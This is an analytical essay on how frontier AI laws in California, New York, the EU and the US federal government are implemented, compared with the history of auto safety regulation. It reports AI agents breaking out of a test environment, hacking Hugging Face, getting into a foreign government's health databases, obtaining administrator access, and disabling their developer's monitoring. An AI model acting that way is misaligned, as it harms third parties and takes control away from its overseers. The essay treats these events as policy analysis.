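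OES cannot fine anyone. It must let the public report incidents too, and from January 2027 it must publish an anonymized summary every year. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders have no easy way to check how many OES received in the law's first year. If a comparable federal reporting rule ever exists, OES can let developers follow that rule instead of California's.

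The Department of Technology advises the legislature each year, starting by January 1, 2027, on whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. If companies learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations will miss them. But the department can only recommend a change, which the legislature would have to pass.

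Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 percent of a year's sales, and the best-known developers earn far more. The 1966 Act capped a carmaker's penalties at $400,000 for a related series of violations, or about $4 million in today's money.

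SB 53 created no new regulator and appropriated no money, so existing staff at all three bodies have to do the work alongside their other duties.

The first public accusation under the law came within six weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that its framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI believed it was complying and that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Prosecutors often refuse to comment on such questions, for good reasons, but outsiders then cannot tell whether the office rejected the claim after examining it or never examined it.

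### An attack that the law did not cover

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) recounts these events and, citing Politico, reports that SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules did not cover the attack and that OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

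The gap comes from how SB 53 defines a critical safety incident. Theft of a model, or loss of control over one, counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only in a disaster on the scale described above. The closest fit is a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face arguably met that description, but the state would have trouble fining a company that read the wording differently.

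OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. Constantin notes that it was the first major AI company to ask for changes. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity rules throughout a model's development.

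OpenAI's definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face. It would probably not cover a model that disabled its developer's monitoring without affecting anyone else, though that may be more worrying to people concerned about losing control of AI. Such a case is realistic, since OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, an Associated Press story published by KSL.

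### California v. OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. His office had said two months earlier that it was investigating the attack (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with models, and in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment. The complaint also alleges that other agents got into a foreign government's health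 databases, and that a group of them obtained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI. The state says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The suit, California's largest against a frontier developer, apparently does not rely on SB 53, the law the state wrote for such developers. Early reports described it as a suit about unfair competition and public nuisance, and the complaint's caption cites the laws on both: section 17200 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which is the Unfair Competition Law, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which deals with public nuisances. The caption does not cite SB 53, which is in another part of the Business and Professions Code. SB 53 is also not among the claims listed in *Vinyas's Shortform*, a summary on the forum LessWrong (Vinyas, 2026).

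The Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. According to Vinyas's summary, the state says OpenAI acted unlawfully by creating a public nuisance, unfairly by building very capable models without matching safeguards, and fraudulently by misleading the public about safety. The state also counts the agents' use of impersonation and stolen credentials as deception. A public nuisance is something that harms or obstructs a whole community, and California counties have brought public nuisance claims against makers of lead paint. Applying the concept to testing AI models is more novel, and a judge may not accept it.

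Bonta probably chose these older laws for practical reasons. SB 53 apparently did not require OpenAI to report the attack, and its remedy against a developer is a fine. Under the older laws, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up any profits from the practices at issue. Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are at most $2,500 per violation, but a court can count a great many violations.

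Some of the allegations resemble violations of SB 53, which forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and ignoring its own internal policies. To win under SB 53, however, the state would have to connect a misleading statement to catastrophic risk as the statute defines it, or show that OpenAI ignored policies in its published framework. It does not have to prove either under the Unfair Competition Law.

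The state's trouble getting information may matter as much as the legal theory. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that Bonta accused OpenAI of repeatedly obstructing his investigations. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. SB 53 gives no state official the power to inspect a developer's systems, so when a company resists, the state has to go to court.

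OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. He also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to.

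Pusateri has a point that OpenAI was singled out, since Anthropic and Meta had breakouts too, but this is a weak defense. The state can still sue those companies, and OpenAI's conduct could be unlawful even if its competitors did the same. Vinyas calls the obstruction claim "pretty damning" if true, and doubts that OpenAI's public posts about the importance of transparency could then have been sincere. Only the court can determine which account of the investigation is right.

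If the case gets that far, the judge will also have to decide which safeguards are adequate. Johnson notes that evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. Whether that is negligent or the current state of the art is a hard technical question, and California has no expert agency for frontier AI that could answer it.

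The complaint lists eight lawyers besides Bonta, far more than the one or two part-time lawyers the CPSC once had for a case against the world's largest retailer. But the state's lawyers also have other AI cases. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over claims that its chatbot harms children, the Associated Press reported, and Florida's attorney general had brought a separate case in June. Four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups sued five AI companies under the same Unfair Competition Law, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

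### New York's RAISE Act

New York has done more than California to create a dedicated regulator. Its RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature's 2025 version would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a milder law that follows SB 53 closely and has lower fines.

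Large frontier developers will have to publish safety frameworks and send the state an assessment of catastrophic risks every quarter. They must also register, file a disclosure statement at least every other year, and pay fees that fund the oversight. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) lists these duties. Any frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, a fifth of the time California normally allows. But the final text borrows heavily from SB 53, so the deadline may not apply to another attack like the one on Hugging Face.

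The reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. DIGIT will also accept reports from the public and publish a yearly account of incidents, including any changes to the law it recommends.

DIGIT got its first full-time employee a little over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect. On September 21, 2026, Hochul announced that Marc Gilman would be its deputy director and oversee the law (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman is a technology lawyer who had run compliance for an AI security company. The state said staff from the Department of Financial Services with expertise in AI and cybersecurity were already working on the law, and that more full-time staff would join DIGIT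 in the following weeks and months.

A compliance lawyer is a sensible first choice for an office that must begin by registering companies and collecting documents. Its later work will be harder, because staff will have to read each quarterly risk assessment and judge whether the company's tests support its conclusions. People who can do that are the ones AI companies most want to hire.

The fees could help with this, because DIGIT can charge the companies it oversees, whereas NHTSA and the CPSC have depended on Congress for their money every year. How much DIGIT achieves will depend on how high the state sets the fees and whether it lets DIGIT spend them on salaries that can attract technical staff.

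DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, and large developers have until January 1 to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). On November 17, the day after California sued OpenAI, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. The unit, which was still hiring when it was announced, will be led by Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division. In September, James's office had publicized a portal for tech workers to report dangerous AI development.

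James can sue large developers for failing to file a required report, or for making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance with their own frameworks. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. DIGIT can impose penalties for some violations of the disclosure and fee requirements without asking the attorney general to sue. James's power to sue does not seem to extend to smaller frontier developers, although they also have to report incidents.

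DIGIT also has to decide how much to ask for beyond the statute's minimum. Hochul said the state could investigate safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI systems. Before the law took effect, she promised to look for ways to build on it.

### The European AI Office

The EU's AI Act is much broader than the two state laws, but one chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces that chapter, and national authorities enforce most of the rest.

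Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The European law requires more than SB 53 because developers must reduce risks regardless of what they have promised in their own frameworks.

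A code of practice published in July 2025 fills in the Act's details, and developers can follow it to show that they comply. Independent experts wrote it with input from companies and advocacy groups. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act but has to show compliance in some other way, so the AI Office has the extra work of judging a method it did not help design.

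Under the code, a company must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including a cyberattack, within five days. This definition fits the Hugging Face attack much better than SB 53's does. But the Act applies to models that companies put on the European market, so it might not cover an experimental model inside an American laboratory.

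The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Act gave the Commission no power to enforce them for another year. Until then, the AI Office could only advise and persuade. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had stronger formal powers than either state. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and ask for access to the source code. It can order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in revenue, the maximum is €300 million, which could matter financially in a way that a $1 million penalty wouldn't.

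In November 2025, little more than a year after the Act became law, the Commission proposed to postpone another part of it, the rules for high-risk uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring. Those rules were due to apply in August 2026. The proposal would have delayed them to as late as December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. It did not change the August 2026 date for enforcement against developers of general-purpose models.

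The Commission put the AI Office's staff at more than 125 in 2025. That makes it by far the largest of these bodies, but only some of its staff work on frontier models. The office also promotes AI research, helps European companies adopt the technology and works on international policy. Only one of its units specializes in AI safety, and that unit's staff have to oversee every major developer that sells in Europe.

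Unlike California's Department of Technology, the Commission can adjust the computing threshold through secondary legislation, without a new Act, and can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to such models. The Commission still has to decide how readily to use these powers, and how hard to press a large American company that declines to cooperate.

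### The federal center and the push to override state laws

The US government's main experts on frontier models work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration announced it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and shifted its mission toward national security and American competitiveness.

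CAISI tests models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also develops voluntary standards, evaluates foreign AI systems, and is the industry's main government contact for testing. It is not a regulator and cannot require a company to hand over a model, report an incident or delay a release. Instead it relies on agreements like those that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, which gave it access to major new models before and after their release.

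In March 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million to establish the institute, about a fifteenth of the CPSC's 2025 budget. That would be very little for a regulator, but it goes further at the institute, a small testing center that can draw on its parent agency's scientists. A more basic weakness is that the Commerce Department created the institute on its own, and no statute defines its mission. Lutnick could therefore redirect it without asking Congress, and a successor could do the same.

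Federal officials have put more effort into limiting the state laws than into replacing them. In 2025 House Republicans included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI in a budget bill. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

President Donald Trump then tried to do part of this by executive order. In December 2025 he called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and announced an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws inconsistent with it. He also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some of those states, and asked for a draft preemption law for Congress to consider.

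The order cannot preempt SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because a president can't displace a state law by disagreeing with it. The task force would have to persuade a court. Congress has not passed an AI safety law for SB 53 to conflict with, so the task force lacks its simplest argument, that federal law overrides the state's. It could still argue that the states are burdening interstate commerce or forcing companies to speak, and either argument could occupy a state's lawyers for years even if it failed.

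A White House official told Newsday that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hold back American innovation. That concern is reasonable in general, since developers sell the same model nationwide, but it is weaker for the New York and California laws because Hochul modeled hers on California's. A developer that meets New York's 72-hour deadline will normally also meet California's 15-day deadline.

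Congress could settle the matter by passing a federal law. In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed requiring developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut off their systems. In mid-November a comprehensive AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic was still pending in Congress, Barmann noted. Any federal law could preempt the state laws, depending on its wording. If it did so without creating a funded regulator, voluntary testing at CAISI would be most of what remained.

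| Law or body | Who carries it out | Staff and money | Strongest measure | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services takes reports, Department of Technology advises on definitions, attorney general sues | Existing staff, no appropriation in the law | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026; the state's suit against OpenAI apparently relies on other laws |
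| New York's RAISE Act | DIGIT takes registrations and reports, attorney general sues | First full-time hire at DIGIT in September 2026, attorney general's unit still hiring; fees on large developers | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Registration open since November 10; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | AI Office of the European Commission | More than 125 staff in 2025, only some of them on frontier models | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of a model | Enforcement powers since August 2, 2026; older models have until August 2027 |
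| US federal government | CAISI, by voluntary agreement | Up to $10 million set aside in 2024 | None | No comprehensive AI law; executive order against state laws since December 2025 |

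## Whether the causes of weak implementation apply to AI laws

Writers on AI often cite the history of car safety, mostly to argue about whether to regulate at all. Tech Policy Press' *California Is Getting Its AI Act Together* credits laws on seat belts, airbags and speed limits with letting people drive safely, and argues that clear rules would help AI companies too, because innovation depends on trust. Third Bit's *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* compares the tech industry's objections to carmakers' claims that each new requirement was premature and that buyers would choose safety if they wanted it.

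Other writers draw the opposite lesson. Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, in R Street's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, criticize safety advocates for accepting the old auto safety regime as an adequate baseline and for helping to defeat two bills in 2017 that would have sped up the introduction of self-driving cars. Quillette's *Lessons for Big Tech from Ralph Nader’s ‘Sack of Detroit’* treats Nader's campaign as a warning about politicians turning on an industry. It points out that deaths per mile driven had fallen 80 percent between the early 1920s and the late 1950s, and that carmakers put padded dashboards and similar equipment in all their cars once the government demanded it in the cars it bought.

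A narrower argument concerns laws that have already passed. According to this argument, six conditions weakened the auto and product safety laws and also hold for AI, so AI laws will probably disappoint too. The comparison is much stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

### Decisions the statutes leave open

The 1966 and 1972 Acts required little of companies until an agency wrote a standard. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are better designed on this point. They put the main duties in the statute itself, so a developer can't postpone them by fighting a rule. SB 53 took effect about three months after Newsom signed it.

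But somebody still has to decide which companies the duties cover, and *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) shows how hard that is. SB 53 counts the computing used at every stage of training, including fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular use. Airbnb makes heavy use of Qwen, a model that anyone can download and modify. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer. Neither Airbnb nor the state could easily check, because Qwen's developer, Alibaba, did not disclose how much computing it used to train the model.

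If a law counted only a company's own computing, a company could escape it by fine-tuning somebody else's frontier model and selling the result. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, creates a similar gap, since the small model can rival the large one with far less computing.

Curl proposes counting all computing but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business. He wants California's Department of Technology to settle the question, but the department can only recommend a new definition to the legislature. He expects years of litigation and conflicting rulings if there is no official answer.

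An earlier California bill, SB 1047, came closer to solving this problem. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note, examines the bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. One version covered any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as those above the computing threshold, but legislators dropped that clause under pressure from tech companies.

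Someone also has to decide whether a company followed its own framework. Suppose a framework promises "appropriate safeguards" before a developer releases a dangerous model. To prove a violation, the attorney general would have to show what was appropriate, probably by pointing to what other developers do. Curl describes this problem in another California law, which requires chatbot companies to take "reasonable measures" to protect minors. If industry practice defines what is reasonable, the law can force the worst companies to catch up but gives the others little reason to improve. NHTSA had much the same problem when it mostly required equipment that carmakers were already installing.

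A disclosure rule can also result in nothing more than disclosure. In June 2021 NHTSA ordered manufacturers to report crashes involving automated driving systems. *The Road to Optimal Safety* (Fodouop, 2023) complains that the order set no safety requirements and that the agency used the reports only to publish high-level statistics. California's Office of Emergency Services could easily do the same with the reports it receives under SB 53, which requires it only to produce an annual summary.

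### What companies could challenge in court

NHTSA lost several early cases because judges wanted proof that new equipment was practicable. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem, since a developer can hardly argue that its own framework is impossible to follow. The problem would return if an agency set a technical standard, such as a maximum rate at which AI agents may break out of a test environment. The agency would then need a test that gave the same result in every laboratory. NHTSA lacked such a test when it lost the crash-dummy case in 1972.

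In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that required federal judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they can still find the agency's reading persuasive. Some people think this change has made federal regulation much harder.

*Loper Bright* matters less to the comparison than it first appears, because it did not change hard look review, which covers an agency's evidence and reasoning. NHTSA's six early losses all came before *Chevron*, so the agency could not rely on *Chevron* deference when it needed it most. And a court struck down NHTSA's weak tire-pressure rule in 2003, while *Chevron* was still in force.

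*Loper Bright* matters most where Congress leaves an important term undefined. If a federal law regulated "frontier models" without defining them, a judge could decide whether a distilled model counts and would not have to follow the agency's technical opinion. Congress can largely prevent this by expressly telling the agency to define the term. An agency that tried to regulate AI under an old statute would have a harder time, because the Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that agencies need clear authorization from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance.

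The decision also interprets a federal statute, so it doesn't control how state courts treat state agencies. Curl expects courts to give some weight to guidance from the California agency that carries out a law. The EU's courts can review the Commission's fines in full and cancel, reduce or increase them.

The First Amendment is a more serious problem for disclosure laws, because it limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has let states require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell, as long as the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. A list of the tests a developer ran would probably qualify, but an assessment of whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe might not, because it is partly a matter of opinion and is controversial.

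In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, sided with companies against parts of two California laws. One required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The other required online businesses to assess and report how their services might harm children. SB 53's risk assessments look somewhat like the second requirement. But the court worried that California was using these reports to influence what people could say or see online, and that concern is much weaker for a report on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

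The First Amendment objection is strongest when the state writes the words a company must publish. *The Right Not to Speak* (Calvert, 2026) argues that California can't make social media platforms display its warnings about the dangers of using them. Calvert thinks such laws force companies to express the state's views and waste taxpayers' money on litigation. The objection is weaker against SB 53, which lets each developer write its own framework. It is weaker still against the law's ban on misleading statements, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech.

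Early rulings have favored the states, though they settle little. A district court refused to block a California law that requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that California has asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold that ruling against Elon Musk's xAI.

xAI also sued Minnesota over its ban on AI tools that create fake nude images. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a judge refused in September 2026 to suspend the ban, mainly because the company had waited about three months to sue. The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on free speech, and the company has appealed.

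A loss in court would damage SB 53 more than any single defeat damaged NHTSA. NHTSA still had dozens of other standards after it lost the one on truck brakes. If a court struck down SB 53's disclosure duties, little of the law would remain except its whistleblower protections.

### Changes of administration

Reagan's appointees could repeal or abandon federal rules, and Trump could fire most of the CPSC's commissioners, but neither president could have fired a state attorney general. On October 14, 2026, attorneys general from eight states filed coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that they accuse the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing. If one of those states elected an attorney general friendlier to OpenAI, the other seven cases would continue.

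Trump's executive order of December 2025 does not seem to have intimidated the states much. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group that has opposed every federal preemption effort since the order, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

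The group's argument is sound for an executive order, but Congress can override these laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would do so. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording would probably cover most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the plan does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

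Frazier and Thierer would go further and stop states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading models. They have a reasonable case for one national rule, since a developer can't easily train a separate model for each state. But a national rule would put enforcement back under the president, and a new administration could weaken enforcement everywhere.

The November 2026 elections may change what Congress is willing to pass. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks they could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but not end the patchwork of state laws.

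State governments also reverse themselves. Colorado had already repealed its ban on "algorithmic discrimination" when the Trump administration singled it out in July 2026, while proposing action against state AI laws it considered ideological (Sequeira 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). California's commitment to SB 53 will face an early test when Newsom's term as governor ends in January 2027.

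### What regulators can find out

In 1966, carmakers knew far more about cars than the government did. But anyone with enough money could buy a car, crash it and publish the result, and NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety did so for decades. Outsiders can test a released AI model in much the same way, but they can test an unreleased one only if the developer lets them, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test inside OpenAI.

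METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how extensive voluntary access can be. Anthropic gave METR this access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but kept the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that these redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them.

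This is better than no outside review, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgment, and METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. By contrast, a manufacturer that doubts the Insurance Institute's rating of a car can repeat the crash test.

Developers have legitimate secrets, and a regulator can examine them without publishing them. The EU's AI Office, for example, has the power to demand documents and test models itself. But if only the regulator sees the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the regulator is doing its job. In the US, a nonprofit watchdog has already sued the Trump administration for information about what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

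AI could in principle be easier to investigate than cars were. Developers can record every command an agent runs, whereas NHTSA's early investigators had to rely on wreckage and witnesses. But self-driving cars are a discouraging precedent. Fodouop notes that such a car can collect a terabyte of data in less than an hour, yet NHTSA's 2021 order asked manufacturers to describe crashes in a text box on a PDF form. He urges the agency to reconstruct crashes from the cars' own data and update its standards after each one. To do the same for AI, California would need the right to see developers' logs, which SB 53 doesn't provide.

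For now, a small office that lacks experts still has to hire people who can design evaluations rather than rely on AI. METR recently asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Delay when the technology keeps changing

The full airbag mandate took almost thirty years, but it was useful even then, because people were still dying in frontal crashes and airbags protected against them. A very late AI rule might be useless, because the models it was written for would be long obsolete.

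METR tracks progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

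If that pace continued, the growth during any delay would be 2 raised to the number of months divided by 3.6. Some ordinary legal delays would then look like this:

| Delay | Months | Growth in time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| From the EU's duties for general-purpose models to the power to enforce them | 12 | 10 times |
| The CPSC's original timetable, from first notice to a rule in force | 15 | 18 times |
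| From Congress's order on automatic emergency braking to NHTSA's rule | 30 | 320 times |
| Obernolte and Trahan's proposed ban on state laws | 36 | 1,000 times |

Nobody knows whether the trend will last three more years, and a model that can work ten times longer isn't necessarily ten times more dangerous. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and Newsroom America reports that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment, such as scoring philosophical arguments. Still, a safety test designed for a model that can work alone for an hour may miss what a model that can work alone for a week could do.

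The statutes' computing thresholds will also become outdated. *Boiler Wrecks* cites a projection that training a model with 10²⁶ operations would cost $31 million by 2029, down from about $155 million in 2024. Many more companies could then afford to cross SB 53's threshold, but most of the law's duties would still apply only to those with large revenues.

The other important difference is whether people can correct a mistake. The airbag delay may have caused 15,000 to 40,000 deaths, but Congress could still require airbags in 1991. Advocates worried about catastrophic AI risk think some failures would leave nobody able to respond.

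Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this view of METR's Anthropic assessment. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems without much human help.) METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz thinks full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away and would probably kill everyone if it came that quickly.

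METR's estimate is about speed. The prediction of extinction is Mowshowitz's own, and many researchers consider it far too pessimistic. But even a small risk would matter here. A one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone in the United States equals about 34,000 expected deaths, which is within the range of deaths estimated for the whole airbag delay. Some people reject calculations with such small probabilities, for good reasons. They could still agree that a law can be fixed later only if people survive its failure with enough control to fix it.

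### The case for going slowly

Slow implementation also prevents some bad rules. The ignition interlock turned many drivers against NHTSA, and a rushed airbag mandate in the 1970s might have killed more children than the later one did. *Boiler Wrecks* cites Britain's Red Flag Acts as another example of regulation that did unintended harm. For a time, they required someone to carry a red flag on foot ahead of a self-propelled vehicle.

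Frazier and Thierer worry about an "invisible graveyard" of people who die because excessive caution delays a useful technology. They think an earlier national framework for self-driving cars would have saved many of the more than 278,000 people who died in US traffic crashes from 2018 to 2024. That seems too optimistic, at least for the first few years, because Waymo, Google's self-driving car unit, did not open its fully driverless service to the general public in Phoenix until October 2020. But they are right that excessive caution can cause deaths, and Fodouop agrees that standards for self-driving cars can do so by being too strict as well as too lax.

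Regulators may also not know enough about AI yet. AEI's *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* argues that risk-management rules rest on the assumption that consequences are known and risks can be quantified, and that regulators may be borrowing measures that worked for other technologies. The GW Regulatory Studies Center sees the auto safety system as a good example of agile governance, which can support both safety and innovation as technology changes.

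NHTSA could wait for technology to mature partly because recalls dealt with defects in the meantime. A cracked wheel usually hurts only a few people before the manufacturer replaces the rest. The first serious failure of a frontier model might do much more harm. And once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall every copy.

Whether a regulator's caution protects people also depends on whether companies can sell the product in the meantime. Third Bit recounts how Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly asked for more data on thalidomide instead of approving it. Her caution protected Americans because the company could not sell the drug without approval. Carmakers, however, could sell cars without airbags while NHTSA studied airbags, so the agency's delay left people exposed. The AI laws mostly resemble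 the car rules, since a developer can usually release a model while officials are still reading its paperwork. The case for careful rulemaking is therefore weaker for AI unless developers must also delay the most dangerous releases, a requirement Frazier and Thierer would presumably oppose.

Regular revision would partly address the concern about bad rules. For California's law on labeling AI-generated content, Curl suggests that the attorney general periodically review which techniques have become feasible and give companies perhaps 12 to 18 months to adopt them. That would be quick for a car standard, but at the current pace measured by METR, AI time horizons would grow 10 to 32 times in that period.

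### Pressure without a yearly death toll

Car crashes kept killing tens of thousands of Americans every year after 1966. These deaths gave doctors, insurers and bereaved parents a reason to keep pressing NHTSA, and gave officials figures to cite when they asked for money. Even that did not prevent the budget cuts of the 1980s. Officials have no such figures for a catastrophe that has never happened, and an agency that prevents one may be unable to show that it did.

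*What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an IEEE Spectrum essay by a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, contrasts language models, which may give you nonsense, with self-driving cars, which can kill you. AI agents can now do much more than produce nonsense, but their most worrying failures still have few identifiable victims.

Near misses can create some of the missing pressure. Within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that advocacy groups sued five leading AI companies in November 2026 to halt further development. A disaster abroad can also be enough to make Congress act. Thalidomide harmed at least 10,000 children, nearly all outside the United States, and Congress still responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove their drugs worked.

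But private lawsuits are a poor way to keep up pressure over a risk that hasn't materialized. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubt people can easily sue over an existential threat before a disaster happens. Public Citizen's second tire-pressure case failed on similar grounds. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property, but the attorney general doesn't have to. The pressure therefore depends heavily on what a few elected officials choose to pursue.

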